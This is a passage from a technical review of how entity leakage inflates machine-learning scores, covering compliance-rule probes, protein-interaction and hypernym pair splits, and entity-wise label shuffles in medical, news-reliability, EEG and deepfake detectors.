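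#### Detecting broken rules

A tiny gap can also be misleading. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors meant to judge whether a situation violates a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The paper's probe averages a language model's activations separately over compliant examples and violations, then scores a new case by its position along the line between the two averages.

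In the main dataset, 68% of the test cases share a rule with a training case. Restricting the test to unseen rules changed the AUC by only 0.006, with scores of 0.956 and 0.962. The probe appears to have learned to apply rules that were not in its training data.

The probe doesn't use the rules, so it can't benefit when a test rule also appears in the training data, and holding out rules has no effect. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case and refitted the probe, the AUC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Replacing each rule with one from an unrelated area of regulation also gave 0.955. Looking up rules would have helped little anyway, because a probe given only the rule scored just 0.563.

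The probes seem to respond to situations that sound like violations. To test this, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two situations, where each situation breaks one rule and complies with the other. A detector can only do well by comparing the rule with the situation. The probes, which were not refitted, scored between 0.50 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of the same cases, so the task is solvable.

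The gap was small when only rules were held out, but it widened when the whole dataset was held out. When Sadhu and colleagues fitted the probe to ten other collections of text and tested it on this dataset, its AUC was 0.783, compared with 0.976 for a probe fitted to the dataset itself. Holding out rules had left the dataset's style and subject matter in both the training and test data.

### Why the gaps differ so much

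Recognition can only correct errors that a classifier would otherwise make, so the last column of the table gives each gap as a percentage of the shortfall from a perfect score on new entities. For macro-F1 and AUC, this percentage only roughly corresponds to the recognition rate in the formula for the split gap.

| Task and classifier | Entity | Familiar entities | New entities | Shortfall removed |
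|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, BERT | Publisher | 0.802 | 0.355 | 69% |
| News, LSTM | Publisher | 0.655 | 0.315 | 50% |
| Crop readings, random forest | Series of readings | 0.885 | 0.653 | 67% |
| Crop photographs, ResNet-50 | Date | 0.823 | 0.762 | 26% |
| Waste, MobileNetV3-L from scratch | Object | 0.982 | 0.795 | 91% |
| Waste, MobileNetV3-L pretrained | Object | 1.000 | 0.979 | 100% |
| Wrong answers, activation probe | Person | 0.904 | 0.765 | 59% |
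| Wrong answers, phrase deletion | Person | 0.917 | 0.908 | 10% |

As expected, scores fall most where entities are easy to recognise and nearly determine the label, as with waste objects, news publishers and series of greenhouse readings. A photograph's date is a weaker clue to the disease, because photographs taken on the same day can show several diseases.

The pretrained waste network and the phrase-deletion detector both have gaps of about two points or less, but for different reasons. The detector made almost as many errors on familiar people as on new ones. The waste network made no errors on familiar objects, so its gap was small because it also made few errors on new ones. On harder photographs, where the network makes more mistakes on new objects, its ability to recognise familiar ones could produce a large gap.

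The photographs from Dhaka may be an example. The team that collected them split them at random by image and reported accuracies of up to 99.7% with pretrained networks. The best network that Jahan and colleagues trained on their own photographs was 83% accurate on the Dhaka photographs, across the 11 classes that the two collections share. The change of region may explain much of this difference, but the Dhaka photographs are probably hard enough for a pretrained network that a test on new objects would be worthwhile.

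## Records that join two entities: proteins and word pairs

A researcher can hold out a patient or a publisher by moving all the records from that patient or publisher to the test set. This is harder when every record joins two entities. A dataset of protein interactions, for example, contains protein pairs labelled "interacts" or "does not interact". If a researcher moves all of one protein's pairs to the test set, its partners will usually still appear in other training pairs. Under a random split, a test pair can be new even though the classifier has trained on both of its proteins.

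### Three classes of test pair

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sort test pairs into three classes. In a C1 pair, both members appear somewhere in the training data. In a C2 pair only one does, and in a C3 pair neither does.

Suppose there are six proteins, A to F, which can form 15 pairs. The training set contains A–B and A–C, which interact, and B–D and C–D, which do not. The other 11 pairs fall into the three classes as follows.

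| Class | Test pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| C1, both proteins seen | A–D, B–C | 2 |
| C2, one protein seen | A–E, A–F, B–E, B–F, C–E, C–F, D–E, D–F | 8 |
| C3, neither protein seen | E–F | 1 |

Protein A interacts in both of its training pairs and D in neither. A classifier can therefore guess that A interacts with E and that D does not, without using any information about E. This label lookup doesn't help with E–F, for which the classifier needs a general pattern about which proteins interact.

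A random split produces almost no C2 or C3 pairs if most proteins occur in several pairs, because at least one of each protein's pairs nearly always lands in the training set. When Park and Marcotte ran ordinary cross-validation on yeast and human data, more than 99% of the test pairs were in C1. They put only 19.2% of the 241 million possible pairs of human proteins in C1, 49.2% in C2 and 31.6% in C3. All seven prediction methods they tested performed significantly differently on the three classes.

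Park and Marcotte recommend reporting a separate score for each class, so that readers can weight the scores to suit their use. If a method were 90% accurate on C1, 70% on C2 and 55% on C3, its accuracy over all human pairs would be about 69%, but a random split would give about 90%. Park and Marcotte accept a random split if only C1 pairs matter, as long as researchers state this limitation. For pairs of a protein and a drug, they recommend four scores, because a new drug with a known protein is a different problem from a new protein with a known drug.

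### Why protein classifiers scored so well

Many classifiers predict whether two proteins interact from their amino acid sequences. The reported accuracies of those based on deep learning were typically 95 to 99%. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, retrained six of these deep learning classifiers on seven standard datasets, two from yeast and five from humans. For comparison, they also tested simple methods, some using only sequence similarity and others using only which proteins were paired in the training data. Under a random split of the larger datasets, most of the simple methods did about as well as the deep networks.

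Label lookup alone can explain many of these scores. In one human dataset, 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the others include a protein whose training pairs mostly have the same label as the test pair. A program that looked up the label for these pairs and guessed the rest would be right 93.25% of the time, close to most methods' scores. The formula for the split gap gives the same figure if real skill is 0.5 and the program recognises 86.5% of the pairs. In a dataset whose test set was designed to avoid proteins with many partners, the same calculation gives 72.75%, which is also about what most methods scored.

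#### Training on false interactions

Bernett and colleagues also replaced the interacting pairs in the training data with random pairs, while keeping each protein's expected number of partners the same. This is degree-preserving rewiring, where a protein's degree is its number of partners. If w is a protein's original degree, the procedure joins proteins u and v with probability

p(u, v) = w(u) × w(v) / (sum of all degrees).

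For example, the real interactions A–B and C–D might become A–D and B–C. Each protein still has one partner, but the new pairs have no biological meaning. The test set kept its real interactions, so a classifier that depended on learning which sequences fit together should have failed.

Most scores fell only slightly, and the highest was still 97%. Scores this high came from two datasets whose interacting pairs are concentrated on a few proteins while their non-interacting pairs are spread evenly, which makes a protein's number of partners an unusually strong clue. Rewiring may also leave some other signal intact. One program that only searches for similar stretches of sequence still did well on the large rewired datasets, and Bernett and colleagues could not fully explain why.

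#### Testing on dissimilar proteins

A classifier can also improve its score by recognising proteins similar to those in the training data, since proteins with similar sequences often have similar partners. Bernett and colleagues therefore divided the yeast and human proteins into two groups with as little similarity between them as possible. When they trained on pairs within one group and tested on pairs within the other, every method did little or no better than guessing.

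This split roughly halved the training data, which could itself have lowered the scores. In another experiment, they trained the methods on a similar number of pairs that each joined a protein from one group to a protein from the other, then tested on pairs within a single group. Most scores were high again. Many test proteins had now appeared in training, although never with a partner from their own group. Familiarity with the proteins, rather than the amount of training data, therefore probably accounts for most of the difference.

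The experiment does not separate the effect of seeing the same protein in training from that of seeing a similar one, because the split removes both kinds of overlap. The near-random scores therefore apply to proteins unlike any in the training data. A newly studied protein may well have known relatives, and Bernett and colleagues consider existing methods already accurate for proteins that do.

### Scores on a benchmark without the overlap

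Bernett and colleagues published a benchmark built in the same way from human proteins, with 163,192 pairs for training, 59,260 for validation and 52,048 for testing. No protein appears in more than one part. Each protein also has about as many non-interacting pairs as interacting ones, so a classifier gains little from knowing how often a protein interacts. The best existing method was 56% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

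Later methods did better by representing each protein with an embedding from ESM-2, a language model pretrained on protein sequences. In *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) gave these embeddings to one of the older networks, and its accuracy rose from about 53% to 63.3%. The best of several more elaborate designs they tested reached only 64.5%. *ESM2_AMP* (2025) lists an AUC of 0.70 for the best models that use such embeddings, compared with 0.60 for the best of the older methods.

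Reim and colleagues suggest that reliable prediction may need other information, such as the proteins' three-dimensional structure. The similar scores suggest that changing the network's design helps little. The limit probably extends beyond ESM-2, because *ESM2_AMP* also lists TUnA-ProSE, a model that uses a different embedding and does as well as the best ESM-2 models. A richer embedding could still do better.

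ESM-2's pretraining data probably includes the sequences of many test proteins, though without labels for their interactions. This overlap is harmless if the classifier will be used on proteins whose sequences are already public. The review *Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025) proposes a stricter test on interactions that are not yet in a public database.

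### Proteins that differ but fit together in the same way

Some models predict how two proteins fit together in space rather than whether they interact. For these models, *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) argues for splitting the data by the structure of the interface, the region where the two proteins touch, because proteins with quite different sequences can have almost the same interface. In one example, two complexes have nearly identical interfaces, although their proteins have a sequence similarity of only 26.5%.

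The study drew five samples of about 50,000 interactions from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. It split each sample in several ways, always using 90% for training, and counted the test interactions that had a nearly identical interface in the training data.

| How the data were split | Test interactions with a near copy in training |
|---|---|
| At random, by interaction | 86% |
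| By database entry | 65% |
| By date of deposit | 61% |
| By groups of linked or similar sequences | 30% |

The case for splitting by interface is strong if a model has to predict kinds of contact that nobody has seen. But the study did not measure how much the near copies raise scores, so a 30% overlap could matter a lot or very little. The result for the split by date suggests that most newly deposited interactions resemble older ones. A test of how a model will do on next year's deposits should keep that resemblance.

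Splitting by interface is often impossible when the task is to predict whether two proteins interact, because it requires a known structure for each interaction. Even in the well-studied bacterium *E. coli*, only about 9% of the estimated interactions have one.

### Learning that "animal" is the broader word

Word pairs raise the same problem. "Animal" is a hypernym, or broader term, for "dog". Suppose a classifier trains on the pairs dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal, all labelled as correct. It may learn that "animal" is usually the broader term, and then accept any pair that ends in "animal". Levy and colleagues described this effect in 2015 and called it lexical memorisation. They proposed a lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words.

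Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, compared a lexical split with a random one. Their dataset has 70,679 word pairs, a fifth of them hypernym pairs. Some of their classifiers used word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the contexts a word occurs in. Others used the phrases that connect the two words in Wikipedia, such as "X is a Y". The table gives F1 scores for the hypernym class.

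| Method | Random split | No shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| Connecting phrases | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Both | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| Untrained measure of how general a word is | 0.589 | 0.464 |

The drop from 0.901 to 0.700 suggests memorisation, but the table doesn't show how much of this or any other drop memorisation caused. The untrained measure in the last row doesn't learn from labelled pairs, apart from two settings tuned on the validation set, so it cannot memorise which words are usually hypernyms. Its score still fell by 0.125, more than the 0.109 lost by the classifier that uses word vectors. The word pairs left after the lexical split were probably harder, or contained a smaller share of hypernym pairs, which would also lower F1.

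Shwartz and colleagues attribute the drop in their own classifiers' performance to overgeneralisation. Under a random split, the combined classifier learned specific phrases, such as "X is Y published" for magazines. Under the lexical split, it learned only the general "X is Y", which also fits sentences such as "chocolate is a big problem".

#### Similar words

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, trained classifiers on word vectors from four datasets and found no dramatic drop in performance under a lexical split, which keeps the training and test vocabularies disjoint. They suggest that the large drops reported by Levy and colleagues came partly from a lack of training data. Levy and colleagues discarded about half of the pairs and trained on half of the rest, or about 25% of the data. Shwartz and colleagues discarded about 30% and trained on roughly nine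 tenths of the rest, or about 63%.

Their classifiers may still not have learned what makes one word broader than another. Similar words have similar vectors, so a classifier can learn that words in a certain region of the vector space are usually hypernyms. In one dataset, "device" was in the training set and "appliance" in the test set. A classifier that has learned to accept "device" as the broader term will probably accept "appliance" too. Holding out exact words doesn't remove this advantage, which is like the one protein classifiers get from similar sequences.

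To test for this, Shwartz and colleagues added 139 false pairs to a test set by combining words from different hypernym pairs, such as rifle–animal and salmon–weapon. The best classifier labelled 121 of them as hypernym pairs. Its average precision over the top 100 pairs, which reflects how consistently it ranks true pairs above false ones, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an untrained measure that compares the two words rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

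The classifier's output depended mostly on whether the second word is a typical hypernym, much as the output of the compliance probes of Sadhu and colleagues depended on the situation and not on the rule. A test with recombined pairs can expose this shortcut, but a lexical split cannot, because the shortcut works on new words as well as on familiar ones.

### What a disjoint split costs

Separating the entities in both positions means discarding every pair that has one member on each side. If a share v of the words or proteins goes to the training side and pairs form at random, then v² of the pairs remain for training, (1 − v)² remain for testing, and the discarded share is

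2v(1 − v).

Dividing the words equally between training and test sets discards half of the pairs, as Levy and colleagues found. Putting three quarters of the words in the training set (v = 0.75) gives nine times as many training pairs as test pairs and discards 37.5%, somewhat more than the 30% or so discarded in *Hypernyms under Siege*. A separate validation set increases the loss. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan gave all three sets their own vocabulary, because tuning a classifier on familiar words rewards memorisation. They kept 28,295 of their 70,679 pairs, a loss of 60%. Bernett and colleagues also lost about 60% of the known interactions in their protein benchmark when they divided the proteins into three groups.

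The discarded pairs can still be useful for testing. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* (2019) divided proteins into two groups and trained on four fifths of the pairs within the first. The remaining fifth served as the C1 test set, pairs between the groups as C2, and pairs within the second group as C3. The same trained classifier can therefore be tested on all three sets.

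Losing training data does not have to distort the comparison between random and entity-disjoint splits. In *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction*, Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025) used more folds for the entity-disjoint test, so that the classifiers trained on about 7,700 pairs, compared with 7,500 under the random split. The median Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, still fell from just above 0.3 under the random split to about 0.2 on new proteins.

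A disjoint split can also change the class balance. In one human dataset that Bernett and colleagues split, close to half of the pairs were interactions. Their counts imply that interactions made up about 59% of the pairs within one group of proteins, but 43% of the pairs between the groups. They restored the balance by adding or deleting non-interacting pairs. Without such a correction, a change in accuracy or F1 could partly reflect the new balance.

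#### When new pairs contain known members

A test in which both members are new may be harder than the intended use. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan argue that a classifier in use will usually have seen at least one of the two words before, and that knowing how often a word is a hypernym is then legitimately useful. This argument is stronger for human proteins now than it was in 2012. Bernett and colleagues found recorded interactions for 17,269 of some 20,400 human proteins, although their count includes less certain interactions, which Park and Marcotte left out. If a classifier were trained on all 17,269 proteins, about 72% of possible human pairs would be in C1 and only 2% in C3.

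Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues propose keeping the random split but changing the score when researchers want to find new partners for a known protein. They calculate the Matthews coefficient separately for each protein's test pairs, then average the results, giving more weight to proteins with more pairs. A classifier that gives the same answer for all of a protein's pairs gets no credit for that protein. Under a random split, their best classifier scored 0.514 in the usual way and 0.319 by this method.

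The lower figure may still be too high. When the method scores protein A, information about how often A interacts doesn't help a classifier, but the classifier can still rank A's possible partners by how often each interacts with other proteins. Recombined pairs would test for this more directly, because how often each protein usually interacts would stay the same while the correct answer changed with its partner.

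## Tests that scramble labels or predict identity

Bernett and colleagues replaced the real protein interactions in their training data with random ones, which removed most of the task but left the proteins recognisable. A similar control, the entity-wise label shuffle, works on any dataset in which all records of an entity share a label. Researchers reassign the labels at random between entities, so each entity's records still share a label, but that label is now meaningless. They can also train a classifier to identify the entity instead of predicting its label. Both controls show how high a classifier could score by recognition alone.

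### Shuffling labels between people

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used the shuffle to test diagnostic classifiers trained on many records per person. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, their earlier preprint, describes two tests in detail. The first checks whether a classifier has learned to detect the disease, even if it also recognises people:

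1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set, and keep this split throughout.
2. Train a classifier on the true labels and note its test score.
3. Reassign the labels at random between people. All of a person's records get the same new label, in the training and test sets alike.
4. Train a new classifier on the shuffled training labels and score it against the shuffled test labels.
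5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 10,000.

The shuffled scores form the null distribution, the range of scores to expect under the null hypothesis that the classifier has not learned to detect the disease. The alternative hypothesis is that it has, whether or not it also recognises people. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the score with the true labels. Alve adds one to both the number of such scores and the number of shuffles, because the true labelling is also a possible labelling, so the p-value can never be zero.

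The null distribution also gives an informal measure of how much the classifier relies on recognising people. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between features and disease, but a person's records still resemble each other and share a label. If scores with shuffled labels are well above chance (an AUC of 0.5), the classifier must be recognising people.

#### Eight people with two records each

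Suppose people 1 to 4 are ill and people 5 to 8 are healthy. Each has one record in the training set and one in the test set. One of the possible shuffles gives these labels:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | ill | ill | ill | ill | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| Shuffled label | ill | healthy | healthy | ill | ill | healthy | healthy | ill |

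Two of the four people now labelled ill are actually ill, and so are two of the four now labelled healthy. A classifier that detects the disease but can't tell individuals apart would be right about half the time. One that recognises all eight people would get every test record right, because each person's training and test records have the same shuffled label.

Recognising people doesn't help when the split is entity-disjoint, with people 1, 2, 5 and 6 in training and the others in the test set, so accuracy averages about 50% over many shuffles.

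The example also shows two limits of the test. There are only 70 ways to label four of the eight people ill, and swapping every label usually gives the same score. So even a perfect classifier can't get a p-value below 2/70 (about 0.03) under an entity-disjoint split. Under the random split, a classifier that recognises everyone scores 100% with all 70 labellings, so its p-value is 1 even if it could also detect the disease.

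#### A test for recognition itself

The second test gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the classifier does not recognise people. Its statistic is the median of the shuffled scores from the first test. To find the medians expected without recognition, the researcher shuffles the features across all records, so that a person's records no longer have anything in common. The researcher then repeats the label shuffles on these data and calculates the new median. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of new medians that equal or exceed the original one.

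This takes a lot of computing. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* used 1,000 feature shuffles with 300 label shuffles each, which requires training 300,000 classifiers. At one minute per classifier, that would take about seven months.

For AUC there is a cheaper check. If a classifier guesses on n₁ positive and n₀ negative records, and no two records get the same score, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a variance of

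(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀).

A median far above this range is good evidence of recognition, but a median within it doesn't rule recognition out. The check can miss a weak effect because a single AUC varies more than the median of 300.

### Simulated patients and real ones

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* first applies the tests to simulated data in which the disease has no effect. There are 20 people, 13 labelled ill, with 10 to 20 records each, and records of the same person resemble one another. A random forest had an AUC of 0.80 under a random split and 0.57 on new people. Under the random split, 10,000 label shuffles gave a median AUC of 0.77, and about 30% of them reached 0.80, so the score was not evidence that the forest detected disease. None of the 1,000 feature shuffles gave a median as high as 0.77, which confirms that the forest recognised people. The AUC of 0.57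 on new people was also consistent with chance (p = 0.28).

After the researchers added a disease effect, the AUC was 0.97 under the random split and 0.95 on new people, and no run with shuffled labels scored as high. The first test can therefore detect a real effect even when the classifier recognises people to some extent.

In another simulation, ill and healthy people differed on average, but people within each group did not differ from one another. The shuffled median was still 0.55, probably because a shuffle seldom spreads the new labels evenly over the truly ill and healthy. If it labels most of the ill people healthy, a classifier can learn this in training and use it in the test, because the same people are in both. A median slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can tell individuals apart.

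The real data come from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. The main analysis covers 11 men with the disease and 11 men of the same ages without it, each with at least 100 records. Under a random split, a random forest trained on their voice features had an AUC of 0.952, and the median AUC with shuffled labels was 0.954 (p = 0.58). In 30 repetitions with different random splits, the p-value never fell below 0.05. Little's alternative explanation for such gaps between splits is underfitting, but underfitting can't produce an AUC of 0.954 on meaningless labels.

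A second task, tapping on the phone's screen, gave better evidence of disease detection, with p-values of 0.014 under the random split and 0.055 on new people. The scores with shuffled labels were again well above 0.5, so the forest recognised people in this task too.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with more people and fewer records from each. With 240 people, the voice scores under a random split fell, probably because individuals are harder to pick out of a larger group. The true labels began to score better than most shuffled labels, but the forest still could not detect the disease in new people. For tapping, the p-values on new people fell clearly with 290 people, so Little's concern about underfitting was partly justified there, because 11 people in training were too few. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found strong recognition of individuals in two other public collections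 of voice recordings, from 32 and 40 people.

### One set of people, two kinds of label

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, ran the shuffle on EEG data (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) from 50 people. Each recording has two labels: whether the person has Parkinson's disease, which is the same for all of that person's recordings, and whether the person was responding to a standard or an unusual stimulus, which varies between recordings. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the same type of neural network.

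| Task | Labels | Random split | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | True | 98.35 | 67.69 |
| Parkinson's disease | Shuffled between people | 98.15 | 49.60 |
| Stimulus | True | 65.25 | 64.35 |
| Stimulus | Shuffled between recordings | 49.77 | 48.92 |

Replacing the diagnoses with random ones lowered the network's score by only 0.2 points under the random split. A network of the same type also identified which of the 50 people a sample came from, with an F1 of 98.59%. For the stimulus task, which used the same 50 people, the gap between splits was less than a point. The obvious explanation for the contrast is that the network recognised people and looked up their diagnoses, which would not help it classify the stimulus.

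The shuffle is less informative about the stimulus task. Reassigning labels recording by recording also destroys any entity-specific pattern, so it can't show whether the network had learned one. The small gap in scores between the splits is better evidence that such patterns hardly mattered.

When labels vary within a person, another option is to shuffle them separately for each person, which preserves everyone's mix of classes. *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* applied this shuffle to stress detectors that use wrist sensors, and always tested on people who were not in the training data. The AUC after shuffling was 0.48 on two datasets but only 0.30 on a third, in which people differ greatly in how often they are stressed. One likely reason is that holding out a frequently stressed person leaves less stress in the training data, so the detector gives that person's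 records lower scores. An AUC of 0.50 with the real labels would therefore be better than chance on this dataset, but comparing it with 0.5 instead of with the shuffled scores would hide this.

### News sites with random labels

The best-known label-shuffling test outside medicine is in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021). Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to separate reliable from unreliable news, using articles from 2018. Each article was given the label of the site that published it, so recognising the site is enough to get every label right. They compared a logistic regression trained only on article titles with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Half the articles are unreliable, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

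The first three columns of figures are their accuracies in per cent. The last is a prediction from the earlier formula for the effect of recognition.

| Model and input | Random split, true labels | New sites, true labels | Random split, shuffled site labels | Random-split score predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45 | 67.18 | 66.29 | 77.9 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22 | 70.40 | 74.37 | 84.8 |
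| RoBERTa, title and text | 96.94 | 80.36 | 95.04 | 98.0 |

Given titles and text, RoBERTa does almost as well on random labels as on the true ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models only memorise the sites. That conclusion is too strong, because RoBERTa must also have learned something that applies to new sites, where it is still 30 points better than guessing.

The formula can combine the two results. With shuffled labels, a model can only look up a site's label or guess, so an accuracy of 95.04% implies that it recognises the site of about 90% of the articles. If it recognises just as many with the true labels and is right about 80.36% of the rest, its accuracy under a random split should be 0.8036 + 0.90 × 0.1964, or 98.0%. The same calculation for the other two models gives results within half a percentage point of the measured scores. This suggests that all three models recognised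 sites about as readily with the true labels as with the random ones.

The close match is partly luck, because the scores on new sites are uncertain. The 80.36% is an average over five ways of dividing the sites, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points. The five scores ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The standard deviation was about four points for the two models that read only titles.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to resemblance between sites. They measured how close each test site lies to the training sites, and found that the ten sites RoBERTa classified best lie much closer to a training site with the same label than to one with the opposite label. This was much less true of the ten it classified worst. The finding is weak evidence for their explanation because they measured closeness in RoBERTa's own internal representation, which training had shaped to separate reliable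 from unreliable articles. A site that RoBERTa classifies correctly will tend to lie near sites with the same label whether or not their explanation is right.

### Predicting the entity instead of the label

Sharma and colleagues gave their network-traffic decision trees an identifier directly, but a classifier working from medical recordings has to infer who the person is. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, built an identity-only baseline for depression using EEG from 33 patients and 30 healthy people, cut into two-second segments. They trained a classifier to identify the person without showing it any diagnoses, then looked up the diagnoses of the people it named. The resulting predictions, averaged over each person's segments, had an AUC of 1.000.

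A classifier trained on the diagnoses had an AUC of 0.9996 on single segments under a random split, a score that recognition alone could explain. But its AUC on new people was still 0.939, with a standard deviation of 0.045 over ten repeated splits, and Ugail and colleagues point out that the recordings may well contain real signs of depression. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG*, a study of the same recordings with two of the same authors, reports an average AUC of 0.986 on new people for its best model. An identity-only baseline can therefore be perfect even when the data also contain a strong real signal.

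The standard deviation under the random split was only 0.0004. The scores were this stable because recognising these people is easy, though without the other results the stability would look like a sign of reliability.

Ugail and colleagues also measured how well people's identities persist in EEG features over time. In 15 people recorded four times over 199 days, differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in the features, and differences between sessions for 2.4%. A classifier trained on the first day's recordings still identified people on the last day with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.07 for guessing. Splitting these data by session would therefore do little to prevent a classifier from recognising people.

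#### Recognising entities that were not in training

A classifier that names people works only for people in its training data, but one that compares pairs of records can also work for new people. Ugail and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether two averaged recordings came from the same person. On people who were not in the training data, its AUC was at least 0.999 in all four of their datasets.

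*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) adds a control for time. Each pair in its test joins an earlier log record to a later one, which belongs to the same unit in some pairs and to another unit in the rest. The later records in both kinds of pair are matched in time, so neither the date nor the interval between records reveals whether the units match. Tests of this kind measure how much the features reveal about identity, but not whether a classifier trained on the real labels uses that information.

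#### Autism and the movements of a hand

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues combined an identity classifier with a label shuffle in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021). They recorded 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children reaching for a bottle, with 40 movements per child. Their classifier assigned every child to the right group under a random split, but was 75% accurate on new children. Another classifier, trained to identify individual children, made no mistakes.

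When Cavallo and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses between children under the random split, all 100 shuffles scored above 50%. The p-value of 0.17 implies that about 17 of them matched the perfect score obtained with the true labels. On new children, the true labels gave a score of 75%, significantly better than the shuffled labels did (p = 0.01).

Cavallo and colleagues infer that the classifier under the random split learned nothing about autism. The p-value alone can't support that. As in the example with eight people, a classifier that recognises individuals almost perfectly already scores close to 100%, so a real effect could barely raise its score. The result on new children suggests that the recordings do contain a real effect.

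### Faces and voices in deepfake detectors

In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained five networks to detect altered faces (deepfakes) in FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the internal features to identify the person shown. It succeeded to varying degrees for all five networks, even on two collections that the detectors had not seen. The detectors had learned to encode facial identity without being trained to do so.

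To estimate how identity affects a detector's output, Dong and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid. They subtracted the effect of each square on its own from the output and treated the remainder, the effect of the squares in combination, as the contribution of identity. On FaceForensics++, this remainder separated real from fake images with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.996. On another collection, Celeb-DF, its AUC was 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

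The remainder is only a rough proxy for identity, because the squares together can also reveal lighting, expression or a mismatch between the face and its surroundings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information about the whole face fails to carry over to Celeb-DF, but weaker evidence that identity is the reason.

Dong and colleagues then tried to reduce the network's reliance on identity. They created additional fakes by blending existing ones with their source images, often in only one part of the face, and added a module that locates the altered areas. The table gives the AUC in per cent for one network, always trained on FaceForensics++.

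| Training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.88 | 64.05 |
| With cropping, blur, noise and compression | 99.74 | 80.07 |
| Also with additional fakes | 99.75 | 86.68 |
| Also with the module that locates alterations | 99.70 | 91.15 |

The AUC on Celeb-DF rose by 27 points, but 16 of these came from ordinary variation of the training images. Dong and colleagues suggest that this variation also disrupts identity. It may, but it also makes image classifiers more robust in other ways. The additional fakes likewise expose the network to more kinds of alteration. The identity explanation is still plausible, because the finished detector's features revealed less about identity than the standard detector's. Isolating the effect of identity would require a change that suppresses it while keeping the variety of the training images the same.

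Ahmadiadli, Zhang and Khan (2025) applied the same idea to fake speech in *Beyond Identity*. They used real speech by the same speaker to insert artificial flaws into fake recordings, and trained a network to detect these flaws before training it to detect fakes. This improved the F1 score on three other collections, though it was still only 0.23 on one of them. These improvements are again only indirect evidence that the detectors had been relying on the speaker's identity.

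### Being able to memorise and having done so

Modern networks can memorise almost any labels. *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* trained networks to classify fractures near the knee from X-rays. Their final accuracy on the training images was 99.7% with the true labels and 99.6% with shuffled ones, but test scores with shuffled labels stayed at chance. A near-perfect fit to the training data therefore cannot show whether a network has found a real pattern.

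The high scores with shuffled labels under a random split have a similar limitation. A network can reduce its errors on random labels only by memorising entities, but with true labels it may rely largely on a general pattern and may memorise less. RoBERTa's 95% on shuffled news sites therefore shows only that memorising could have produced a score that high with the true labels.

Other results can narrow this gap. Testing one trained classifier on both familiar and new entities, as in the earlier check for underfitting, shows how much it gains from familiarity. Shuffling the labels can then show that label lookup is enough to explain the gain. For the news sites, the agreement between the formula and three measured scores is less direct evidence for the same conclusion.

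Entity leakage during development can produce a worse classifier, even if the final test is sound. A learning algorithm has settings that control, for example, how closely it fits the training data, and researchers usually choose the values that score best on part of that data. Cavallo and colleagues chose them once with random splits and once with splits that held out whole children, then tested both classifiers on children who had played no part in training. The classifier with settings from random splits was 58% accurate, not significantly better than chance, while the other was 75% accurate (p = 0.023 for the difference). Random splits had favoured settings that suit recognising individual children.

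### Shuffling under an entity-disjoint split

Once whole entities are held out, recognition no longer helps, so the shuffled scores centre near chance. Their spread shows how easily a good score can arise by accident when there are few entities. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a classifier trained to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670, while the shuffled scores had a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106. The p-value was 0.099, so the apparent success could easily be chance. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) explains that unequal classes don't invalidate such a test, because the shuffled data have the same imbalance.

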